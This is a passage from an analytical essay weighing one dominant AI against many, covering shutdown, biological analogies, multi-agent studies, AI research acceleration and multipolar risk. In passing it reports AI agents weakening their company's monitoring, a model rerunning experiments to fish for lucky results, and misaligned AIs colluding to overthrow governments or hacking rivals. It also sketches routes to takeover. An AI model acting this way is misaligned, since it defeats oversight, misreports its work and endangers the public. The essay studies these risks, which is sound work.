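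But the law does not prove that such oversight must fail, because its condition may not hold. If the dial had a reset button that returned the pointer to 0 from any position, a single response would deal with every jolt. An off switch could likewise stop every kind of bad behaviour without anyone having to understand it. The switch would have to reach every copy of the AI, and it could be useless if people depended on the AI too much to turn it off safely.

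The law also supports having many AIs less strongly than it may seem to, because it concerns the number of different responses, not the number of controllers. One AI with a thousand different responses satisfies it as well as a thousand AIs with one different response each, and much better than a thousand copies that respond identically. A defender of many systems would have to show that a single system's responses tend to become less varied over time, perhaps because its owner imposes the same rules everywhere.

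Chin and colleagues think there is often a trade-off of this kind. A delivery company that dictated every turn would have obedient drivers who could not get around a closed road. If it gave them more freedom, they could deal with more problems but also do more things the company didn't want. The owner of an AGI would face the same choice. Approving each action would limit the AI to what its reviewers could handle, so a useful AI would need considerable freedom. The owner's control would then depend mostly on whether the AI's aims were good, much as the shepherd's control depends on a well-trained dog.

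### Could a singleton control itself?

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that even an AI that had taken over the world could not stay in control, because it could not remain a single agent with stable values.

The essay's first reason is that the ideas behind a ruler's values stop fitting the world as the ruler changes it. Americans still value liberty, for instance, but the essay claims that the country's own success has made the concept unclear and sometimes harmful. The second is that a large system needs specialised parts, which develop competing interests even when they agree on ultimate values, as the branches of an army do. Other powers normally face outside enemies that force their factions to cooperate, but a singleton would have no such enemies. The essay concludes that "taking over the world is fatal" because the singleton's parts would compete for independence and sometimes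 fight.

Perfect diplomacy between the parts might prevent this. Two AIs that could read each other's code might each prove that the other would cooperate. The essay calls this doubtful because Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results limit what a formal system can prove about itself. It adds that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent many years looking for designs with provably stable values and did not find any.

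These theorems limit what can be proved, but a system may be stable without a proof. Banks keep their accounts consistent across several data centres without proving that their software can never fail. The essay's historical evidence comes from human minds and institutions, and no ruler has ever been able to staff a government with copies of one person. Copies of an AI with the same goals might have much less reason for conflict. Internal disagreement would not necessarily end a singleton either, as long as one authority could settle the disputes.

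The essay is more persuasive about permanence. Nobody has seen a government or a set of values survive unchanged through enormous technological change, so there is reason to doubt that a singleton would last for ever. But it might last for centuries, during which people could suffer greatly, and its collapse might not help them. The essay expects a struggle among new forms of intelligence that may be "incompatible with natural humanity", and suggests that this might be good. Someone who wants people to remain in charge could therefore accept the prediction without being reassured by it.

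### Stopping one system or many

Defenders of a single system can argue that it would at least be easier to stop. A government would know whom to call and which data centres to shut down. If ten owners in ten countries ran powerful AIs, and each had an independent 95% chance of obeying an order to stop, the chance that all ten would obey is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). A network of agents could be even harder to stop, because the agents might pass tasks to one another across borders and there might be no complete list of them.

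This is a serious advantage, but it depends on someone being able to make the sole owner obey. A government could shut down one of ten companies by force, but it might have no way to coerce a company with the only superintelligence, or an insider who had taken control of it. A single AI might also run in data centres all over the world, partly to protect it from fires and power cuts, and having so many sites would make it harder to switch off.

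The number of systems also affects how easy a shutdown would be. If all advanced AI had become too dangerous to run, a single system would probably be easier to stop than many, provided its owner agreed. If only one AI had gone wrong, having others would make it easier to stop, since they could take over its work and perhaps help people find its remaining copies.

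## Do biology and society show that intelligence must be plural?

The problem of stopping a dominant AI would not arise if no single system could become that capable. Some critics expect this, because natural intelligence seems to depend on many parts working together. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural intelligence is distributed. It exists in the arms of octopuses, in swarms of bees and in human societies, and not only in single brains.
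2. Being distributed is what makes it capable and robust.
3. Artificial intelligence should therefore be distributed too.

The examples from biology and society are real, but intelligence and distribution can occur together without one causing the other. "Distributed" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either a society of many individuals or a single human brain made of billions of neurons.

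Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that such comparisons are evidence and not just analogy. Octopuses, slime moulds, single cells and economies all appear to sense, learn, remember and solve problems. People modelled neural networks on brains and trained them on human writing, so Morris considers it special pleading to dismiss the resulting similarities. That is fair, but a list of shared abilities cannot show what produced them. Slime moulds and humans both count as able to solve problems, although humans are much better at it. The individual cases are more informative, because biologists know something about why each one works.

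### Octopuses and bees

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two-thirds of them are in its arms. In 2001 the neuroscientist Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain, then stimulated the nerves in the arm. The arm stretched out much as it does in a living octopus. Apparently the brain starts a movement, and neurons in the arm control the details.

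But an octopus's brain can also guide its arms. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) gave octopuses a transparent maze with food in one of three compartments. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so it could not follow a chemical trail, and the octopus had to guide it by sight. Most learned to do this.

The arms probably do so much partly because octopus nerves are slow, as they lack the fatty insulation that speeds up signals in vertebrates. At 5 metres a second, a signal takes 0.4 seconds to travel a metre to the brain and back, and a crab could escape in that time. A signal in an optical fibre can go around the Earth in about 0.2 seconds, so an AI has less need for parts that decide for themselves. But a chip that performs a billion steps a second would complete 200 million of them in those 0.2 seconds, so a very fast AI with data centres on several continents might also leave many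 decisions to each site.

The octopus is an odd example for critics of centralisation, because octopuses and their close relatives have the most centralised nervous systems of all molluscs and are also the most intelligent. Clams, which are distant relatives, have a few small clusters of neurons and no real brain. A hydra, a tiny freshwater animal whose neurons form a loose net with no centre, can do far less than an octopus, although we would expect it to be more intelligent if spreading neurons out made animals intelligent.

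Honeybees are a better example, because a swarm makes good decisions with nobody in charge. When a colony splits, several hundred scouts look for a new home for about 10,000 bees. A scout that finds a promising hole dances to show the others where it is, and dances for longer if the site is better. Other scouts then inspect the site and may dance for it too. Each scout gradually stops dancing, so support for poor sites fades. Once 20 or 30 scouts are at one site at once, the swarm prepares to move there.

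The biologists Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman (2001) tested this on an island with few natural nest sites. They offered swarms one good nest box and four mediocre ones, and the swarms chose the good box in four out of five trials. No scout had to compare all five boxes. The method works because many scouts check each site separately, so one scout's mistake has little effect on the choice.

Voting also suits animals with tiny brains that can each visit only a few sites. Engineers who imitate swarms often want similarly limited members. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, 2024) quotes one who hopes for agents that are "myopic, mute, senile and rather stupid". An AI that could inspect every site itself would have less reason to hold a vote.

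The scouts also all want the same thing, a good home for the colony. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a group is a society only if its members have their own objectives, which they could pursue even against the group. If a planner, a programmer and a reviewer exist only to produce one piece of software, the whole team is the smallest unit that acts independently. By this standard, a swarm looking for a home is more like one AI with many instances than a world of rival AIs.

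### Insurance in ecosystems

In *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Productivity in a Fluctuating Environment* (1999), the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau found that variety can protect an ecosystem by making its total growth both steadier and higher on average.

For example, suppose a field of one grass yields 10 tonnes in a good year and 2 tonnes in a bad one, and both are equally likely, so the average is 6. A second grass with the same yields is then added, and its good and bad years are independent of the first's. If whichever grass is doing better takes over the field each year, the yield is 10 tonnes unless both do badly, which happens in a quarter of years, so the average rises to 8. If the two grasses always share the field equally, the average stays at 6, but yields vary less. If both grasses have their good years at the same time, adding the second changes neither the average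 nor the variation.

This case is more useful for thinking about AI, because the benefit has a clear cause that isn't specific to plants. AI models that fail in different conditions could also insure against each other's failures, which a monoculture could not do. But one farmer can own both grasses, so the argument supports having several designs, whoever owns them. It also applies only to disasters that a backup would prevent.

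### Evolution's larger wholes

Evans and colleagues base their prediction of a plural future partly on the idea of major evolutionary transitions. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight, including the origins of complex cells, of animals and plants, of insect colonies and of human societies with language. In each, smaller units combined into a larger one, divided the work among themselves and developed new ways to store and pass on information. Evans's co-author Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who explains the idea at greater length in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, thinks AI may be another transition, in which people and machines form the larger unit.

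This is a problematic argument for plurality because the smaller units lose their independence and can then reproduce only as part of the whole. Mitochondria, for example, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes of their own, and the cell's nucleus holds nearly all the others they need.

The larger units also suppress conflict among their parts. An animal's cells all descend from one fertilised egg, so they have nearly identical genes and little to gain from competing. Some cells still multiply at the body's expense, which can cause cancer, but the immune system destroys many abnormal cells before this happens. Honeybee workers likewise eat eggs that other workers lay. Defenders of a singleton could cite the same history, because each transition turns many competitors into one unit with a single set of interests and the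 means to enforce them.

Critics can reply that no organism has absorbed all the others. As Agüera y Arcas points out, bacteria still live alongside complex cells, and solitary insects alongside social ones. That is true, but this variety has not stopped one species from becoming far more powerful than the rest. Gorillas still exist, for example, but their future depends mostly on what people decide. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that humans and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals.

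### Language, writing and cities

Human history also supports the argument. Evans and colleagues point out that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of habitats. Language then let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let them coordinate over longer periods. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy that depended on them.

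Each person also knows much less than they tend to think. Agüera y Arcas describes a study in which most participants could not correctly place the frame, pedals and chain in a drawing of a bicycle, even if they owned a bicycle and cycled often. No single person invented modern technology or understands all of it.

But people have to divide knowledge among themselves partly because they cannot copy it from one brain to another. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, whereas a trained model can be copied with almost no extra work. Speech conveys roughly 39 bits of information a second. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits. Conveying them by speech would take about 1,300 years, while a fast network connection could copy them in under three minutes.

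A single model can also absorb much of what many people have written. Agüera y Arcas calls today's models "compressed distillations" of humanity's collective intelligence. This suggests that AI has depended heavily on plurality in the past, but not that it must be plural in future. A single model would still need new observations from laboratories, instruments and people, but it could collect these even if it had no rivals.

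Capability and robustness often don't go together, though the argument also assumes that they do. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, have little division of labour. According to Agüera y Arcas, they can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with baskets of food. New Yorkers can do many things that the Pirahã cannot, but they depend on millions of specialists and machines to do them. If a nuclear explosion in space destroyed most of America's electronics, many people would soon die, but the Pirahã would hardly be affected.

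Specialisation makes a group more capable, but a group is more robust when several members can do the same job. If ten agents each do a different essential job, a single failure leaves one job undone. If every agent could do every job, and one agent was enough to keep things going, all ten would have to fail before the work stopped. An economy of highly specialised AIs might therefore be very capable but quite fragile.

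### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

Evans and colleagues also cite research on small groups. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether some groups do better than others across many kinds of task, as some people do. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five. In one of their two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Each group then played draughts against a computer.

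Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, about as much as general intelligence does in tests of individuals. It predicted the draughts results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The average IQ of a group's members did not predict those results reliably, and its correlation with *c* across both studies was only 0.15. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people dominated the conversation.

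This seemed to show that a group's intelligence depends more on how its members interact than on how clever they are. Later research makes that doubtful. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 14 studies with 1,359 groups. The correlation between *c* and performance on separate tasks was 0.26, half the figure from the draughts games. Woolley and collaborators had reproduced the factor every time they tried, but every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relationships reliably.

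The same review found almost no relationship between members' average IQ and group performance, but it based this result on only five samples. Earlier and larger reviews had found a correlation of 0.28. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) estimated that members' IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. According to a review cited in *High-performing teams*, a single factor fits well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, but not work that involves planning, creativity or conflict. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* explains that the eye test is also a weak measure, because many people score close to the maximum.

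Even if *c* is real, it is little evidence about whether AI should be plural, because the research mostly compares groups with other groups. Woolley and colleagues had 63 people do a design task alone, but used the results to test whether IQ predicted individual scores, not whether groups did better than individuals.

### When diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page gave a mathematical argument for variety in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their simulation, solvers look for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver can jump ahead by any of three fixed distances between 1 and 12 places, such as 2, 7 and 11. It moves whenever a jump leads to a higher value and stops when none does. In a team, another solver then continues from the same place, until none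 of them can find a higher value.

Teams of the ten best solvers reached an average value of about 92.6, while teams of ten random solvers reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random team will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals from a large enough pool. They assumed that all solvers agree on which solutions are better, that no solver always finds the best one, and that some solver can improve on any solution that is not the best, along with a few technical conditions.

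The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that this theorem has very little content. A huge pool contains many copies of the best solver, so the team of the best individuals is one solver repeated. A large random team contains every kind of solver, and Hong and Page had assumed that one of them could always improve on an imperfect solution. The random team therefore always finds the best solution, which the repeated solver sometimes misses. Thompson also showed that the theorem needed an extra assumption to be true, and argued that the simulation demonstrated the benefits of randomness more than those of diversity.

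The simulation's result also depends on the landscape used. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) changed the landscape so that nearby points had more similar values. Teams of the best solvers could then outperform teams of randomly chosen solvers, because solvers that did well in one part of the landscape were more likely to do well in others.

Thompson's objection is weaker when applied to AI than to people, because a developer can run a million copies of its best model. If all of them get stuck on the same problem, a weaker model that uses a different method may help more than another copy would. But the simulation allows each solver only three jumps. A solver that could use all twelve distances would get stuck only at points where every possible team would also be stuck. Teams have an advantage because each member has so few methods, and a single AI that had learned many methods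 might not have this limitation.

### A debate inside one model

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that the best chains of thought resemble a conversation between people with different views. They gave 8,262 problems to several models and had another AI look for signs of conversation in the reasoning. Even after adjusting for its longer answers, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than a similar model without reasoning training to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. In the reasoning for one chemistry problem, the AI judge identified five perspectives, including that of a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions.

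The researchers then tested whether conversation improves reasoning. They found a pattern of activity inside a smaller model that is linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Reversing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

In another experiment, they trained a small model with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting, yet it began to question and contradict itself more often. Models first trained on dialogues learned faster than those first trained on monologues. After 40 training steps, one model reached about 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with monologues.

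It is less clear that anything social caused the improvement. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per problem, and a person working alone can think "wait, that's wrong" without imagining a second person. In the statistical analysis, checking and similar habits explain only part of the improvement, but the rest could come from something the researchers did not measure.

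Evans and colleagues present this study as evidence that intelligence is inherently social. But all the perspectives came from one model, so if reasoning does need a debate, a single system can provide it. A fact the model has never learned will still be missing from every side of that debate. The debate also takes place inside one company's product, so it does nothing to spread power.

### One agent or several at equal cost

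Researchers can also test directly whether several agents do better than one, but a fair test has to give both the same resources. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example of why this matters. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, average accuracy was 67.0% for a single answer and 71.5% for five agents that debated the question. A vote among the five agents before they debated was 74.7% accurate, so the gain came from making several attempts, and the debate reduced it.

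In the audit, a team of agents did better than a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts. Teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used repeated attempts or a matched budget.

A simple model explains how debate can do harm. Let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that a round of debate corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. A round then changes the share that are right by

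(1 − p)a − pb.

Debate helps less when more of the agents are right at first, and it helps only when that share, p, is below a/(a + b). Suppose a wrong agent has a 20% chance of changing its mind (a) and a right agent has a 10% chance (b), which puts the threshold at 67%. If half the agents are right at first, a round of debate raises this to 55%. If 80% are right at first, it lowers this to 76%, even though wrong agents are twice as likely to change their minds.

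Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts. They limited the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each side could use for reasoning. At every limit above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, for example, single agents averaged 39.0% and debating teams 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debating teams averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but this was too little for either side to do much useful reasoning.

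They explain this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything one agent has read, and M a message based on C. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the full text does, assuming the agent makes good use of everything it has read. But real models can overlook facts in a long document, so a second agent that picks out the relevant parts may help.

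Teams of AI agents do better than a single agent on some practical tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. All had the same tools and a similar limit on total steps. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but the results varied widely.

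In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1%, against 34.9% for a single agent. One agent could study the news while others read company filings or assessed a merger's effects. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent, and only the third agent did anything useful.

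Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. Newer models succeed alone at more tasks, so teams may lose their advantage on today's tasks, though people will probably give them harder ones. Agents that worked separately, with nothing to coordinate them or compare their answers, had the lowest average success rate, 37.0% compared with 46.6% for a single agent. These experiments measured performance on short tasks, so they do not show whether a group of AIs would be safer. The teams that did best also each worked toward a single goal, and the best finance team had a central coordinator.

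Several agents can contribute something that one cannot if they have seen different evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss, and they must work out whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two agents can only guess, but all three can be certain if they share what they saw. However, they may not communicate well enough to do this. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among debating agents in a similar way, the agents did worse than random guessing.

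### When the analogy carries over

An example from nature supports plural AI only if the cause that makes plurality an advantage there is also present in AI. That cause also determines what kind of plurality the example supports, since some causes justify only separate parts and others justify separate designs or owners.

| Why having many helps | Natural or social example | Does it apply to AI? | What it supports |
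| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signals travel slowly | Octopus arms | Only if distance delays a very fast system | Local parts of one system |
| Nobody can copy a mind | Human professions | Mostly not | Little, unless specialists are cheaper |
| Members know different things | Bee scouts | Yes, if something prevents them from pooling the evidence | Separate agents, and sometimes separate owners |
| Members fail in different conditions | Mixed grasses | Yes, if the models really differ | Several designs |
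| Members want different things | Human societies | Yes, if the AIs serve people who disagree | Several holders, or one that everyone can hold to account |

Suppose five hospitals have patient records that the law forbids them to combine. Each could train an AI on its own records, and the five AIs could compare their conclusions. The law would remain a reason to have five AIs however capable AI became. If the law changed, one AI could learn from all the records, and the hospitals would need another reason to keep five, such as wanting a backup or not trusting a single owner with everyone's records.

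## Would a world of many AIs last, and would it be safer?

However good the reasons for having many AIs, one could become powerful enough to shut down the rest. People who want a plural world, in which many AI systems and holders have roughly comparable power, therefore need to show that this balance would last. They also need to show that people would be safer while it lasted, since rival AIs could fight one another, combine against humans or give more people dangerous abilities.

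### When a lead becomes decisive

Whether one system pulls away from its rivals depends mainly on the size of its lead, how much each improvement helps with the next, how quickly capability doubles, and how fast the leader can turn capability into power.

As with the six-month lead considered earlier, the length of a lead means little without the doubling time. For a leader that is 12 weeks ahead, steady doubling gives these results:

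| Capability doubles every | Doublings in 12 weeks | The leader is ahead by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 weeks | 1 | 2 |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 4 |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 64 |
| 1 week | 12 | 4,096 |

With the slowest doubling, the leader might win some extra customers. With the fastest, the same 12 weeks might decide who runs the world.

Steady doubling is itself an assumption. Let A be the capability of an AI that does its own research, so that its rate of improvement depends on how capable it already is:

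dA/dt = cA^r.

The constant c is fixed, and r measures the returns to self-improvement. An r of 1 gives steady doubling, and a larger r gives the hyperbolic growth described earlier. If r is 1/2, capability grows only with the square of time, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's gradually falls towards 1. A leader with a 12-week head start is four times as capable as the follower once the follower has been improving for 12 weeks, but only 1.21 times as capable after 120 weeks.

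Nobody knows the value of r. Developers have had to multiply their computing power repeatedly to get similar reductions in models' prediction errors. This suggests diminishing returns, although a small reduction in error can make a model much more useful. If each new model takes three months to train, a 12-week lead allows time for about one new generation, however good the AI's ideas are. But improvements to the software around a model need no retraining and could come much faster.

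The leader would have to use its advantage before the others caught up. Winning elections or buying up most of the world's chips would probably take years. Breaking into rivals' computers might take only days, and the leader could then delete their models or plant hard-to-find errors in their training code. Whether a world of many AIs lasts could therefore depend on the rivals' computer security. But security that kept out a misaligned AI would also stop a well-aligned one from disarming its dangerous rivals.

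A leader that could beat any one rival might still lose to all of them together. Suppose there are three equal rivals, each 12 weeks behind, and their strengths add up. They can match the leader as long as it is less than three times as capable as each of them, which requires capability to take more than about seven and a half weeks to double. European states formed coalitions like this against Louis XIV and Napoleon. But the rivals would have to notice the danger in time, which may be hard because AI companies don't release all their best models. They would also have to trust one another, and the leader could try to buy one of them off.

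### Small gaps and faster research

The gaps between leading AI developers have been small so far. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee when given some of Epoch's own work.

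The length of task that AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the AI of a company with a 12-week lead could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rivals' AI could. For the same lead to allow tasks 1,000 times as long, task length would have to double about every eight days.

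Task length is only a rough measure of capability, and an even rougher one of power. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems more reliable than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

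Cotra worries that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months would become a much larger gap in capability. There is now some evidence of a speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

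Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, considers what the finding implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. If finding them depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, and only labour increases, then labour must increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because the easiest ideas run out first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

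Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives more of the credit to chips and estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Tripling the rate of progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour with the same number of chips, but only 4.2 times as much with twice as many. This affects whether a world of many AIs would last, because a leader that needs more and more chips will find it harder to extend its lead over rivals that can also buy them.

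AI also still did badly at doing a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its own method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky results. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described this as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that already knew the human method still could not fully match it.

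These findings are compatible because AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Epoch also tested public models, while Anthropic's staff use unreleased ones as well. METR's newer tests suggest the same weakness in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

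*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times what OpenAI measured inside the company and 41 times what Google measured. Naam also discusses the objection that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. If so, the forecasts would look more accurate, but a world of many AIs would look less secure.

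A world of many AIs exists now, and will probably last as long as capability takes months to double. It could end quickly if automated research cuts the doubling time to days or weeks.

### If one company did pull away

Cotra thinks that police, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI. This could work if several companies had comparable systems. But if one company got far enough ahead, only its own AI could counter the AI it had built. Cotra writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." The company could sell the government an AI whose real loyalty was to the chief executive, or keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

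Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) goes further and argues that the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project would have to choose whom its AI obeyed when instructions conflicted, and the easiest choice would be its own governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building their own superintelligence. Nobody could then force the board to give this power back, though it might choose to.

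A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with much more force and can watch it or take it over. A government project would be harder to stop, although other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to stop from outside. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. That preference makes sense if a world government is coming anyway, but a coalition would also weaken the outside pressure that might help prevent one.

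Cotra points out two problems with the seemingly obvious remedy of keeping several companies level with one another. A closer race leaves less time for safety work, and governments would find such a balance hard to arrange. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to check compliance with both rules.

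### Naam's case for many AIs

The computer scientist and science fiction author Ramez Naam is more optimistic about plurality. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) compares a world with one superintelligence, built by the most trustworthy people, with a messier world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Naam argues that people in the single-system world are safe only if the designers get everything right, whereas mistakes in the plural world do less damage because no system or group controls everything and billions of people can protect themselves.

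Naam expects accidents and deliberate misuse, but says the printing press and mobile phones also brought both and still improved life overall. The over-concentration of power, by contrast, caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. Naam therefore thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to treat AI as an exception. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), an interview, adds that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly and that people need broad access to it to defend critical infrastructure.

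History gives strong reasons to fear dictators, but it is a weaker guide to machines that can act for themselves, because earlier technologies such as the printing press could not make plans. Naam says the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, but there has since been a real incident in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's own monitoring. It was minor and fell far short of a takeover.

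The plural societies that Naam admires also had governments that stopped citizens from raising private armies. Their success supports spreading power under shared laws, but it is weaker support for spreading every kind of power. Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's essay, made a similar point by imagining "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

### Competition and ruthless systems

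*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of AIs can fail. AIs with the same goal may get in one another's way, AIs with different goals may fight, and AIs may collude when people need them to compete. The paper also lists selection pressure among the conditions that make such failures more likely, since even if most AIs start out well-behaved, competition may reward badly behaved ones.

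Suppose some AIs spend part of their income on helping people, while others reinvest everything and so grow 5% faster in each round of competition. If the second group starts with 1% of all AI resources, it will have more than half after 95 rounds. That gives people most of a century to respond if a round lasts a year, but less than two years if it lasts a week. A government could remove the advantage with a tax, but it would need to know which AIs to tax and be able to collect.

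Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how a world of many AIs could go wrong without any AI rebelling. In one of its stories, companies buy AI software that advises managers, then let it manage staff directly. The most automated companies make decisions faster and win more business. Automated mining, construction and manufacturing firms begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run without people. Regulators and company boards cannot tell whether the web's activity still benefits anyone. The web gradually uses up resources that humans need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

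The danger in this story comes more from competition than from any one company. If one company slowed down to protect the water supply, another would take its customers. Replacing one company's AI with a better-aligned one might therefore change very little.

One difficulty with the story is that an AI that really served its owners should warn them long before they ran out of drinking water. It could also help them negotiate a treaty or draft a law. The web becomes fatal only if the AIs do not serve people well enough to give such help, or if people cannot act on it together. People often fail to act together on problems they understand, such as overfishing, but they would have more reason to try if the alternative were extinction.

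Competition can sustain many types rather than a single ruthless one. Many species of plankton compete for the same light and nutrients in the sea, and none has eliminated all the others. When one strategy becomes common, rivals that can exploit its weaknesses do better. Cooperation can also be a good way to compete if the parties have similar power, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. A society of AIs might therefore develop rules against theft and violence. But those rules might not cover humans, who might be too weak to be useful partners.

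Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, argues that liberal societies protect their members but have done little for chickens in factory farms, and that giving every person a superintelligent assistant would still leave those chickens without one.

### Collusion against people

The hope that AIs will keep each other in check depends on them not joining forces. Cotra describes a future in which the American and Chinese armies both depend on AI. If both systems are misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments, even with different goals, because each could gain more from dividing the world than from serving its own government.

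Even simple programs can learn to collude. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish any competitor that cut them, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. Stephanie Assad and colleagues later studied German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

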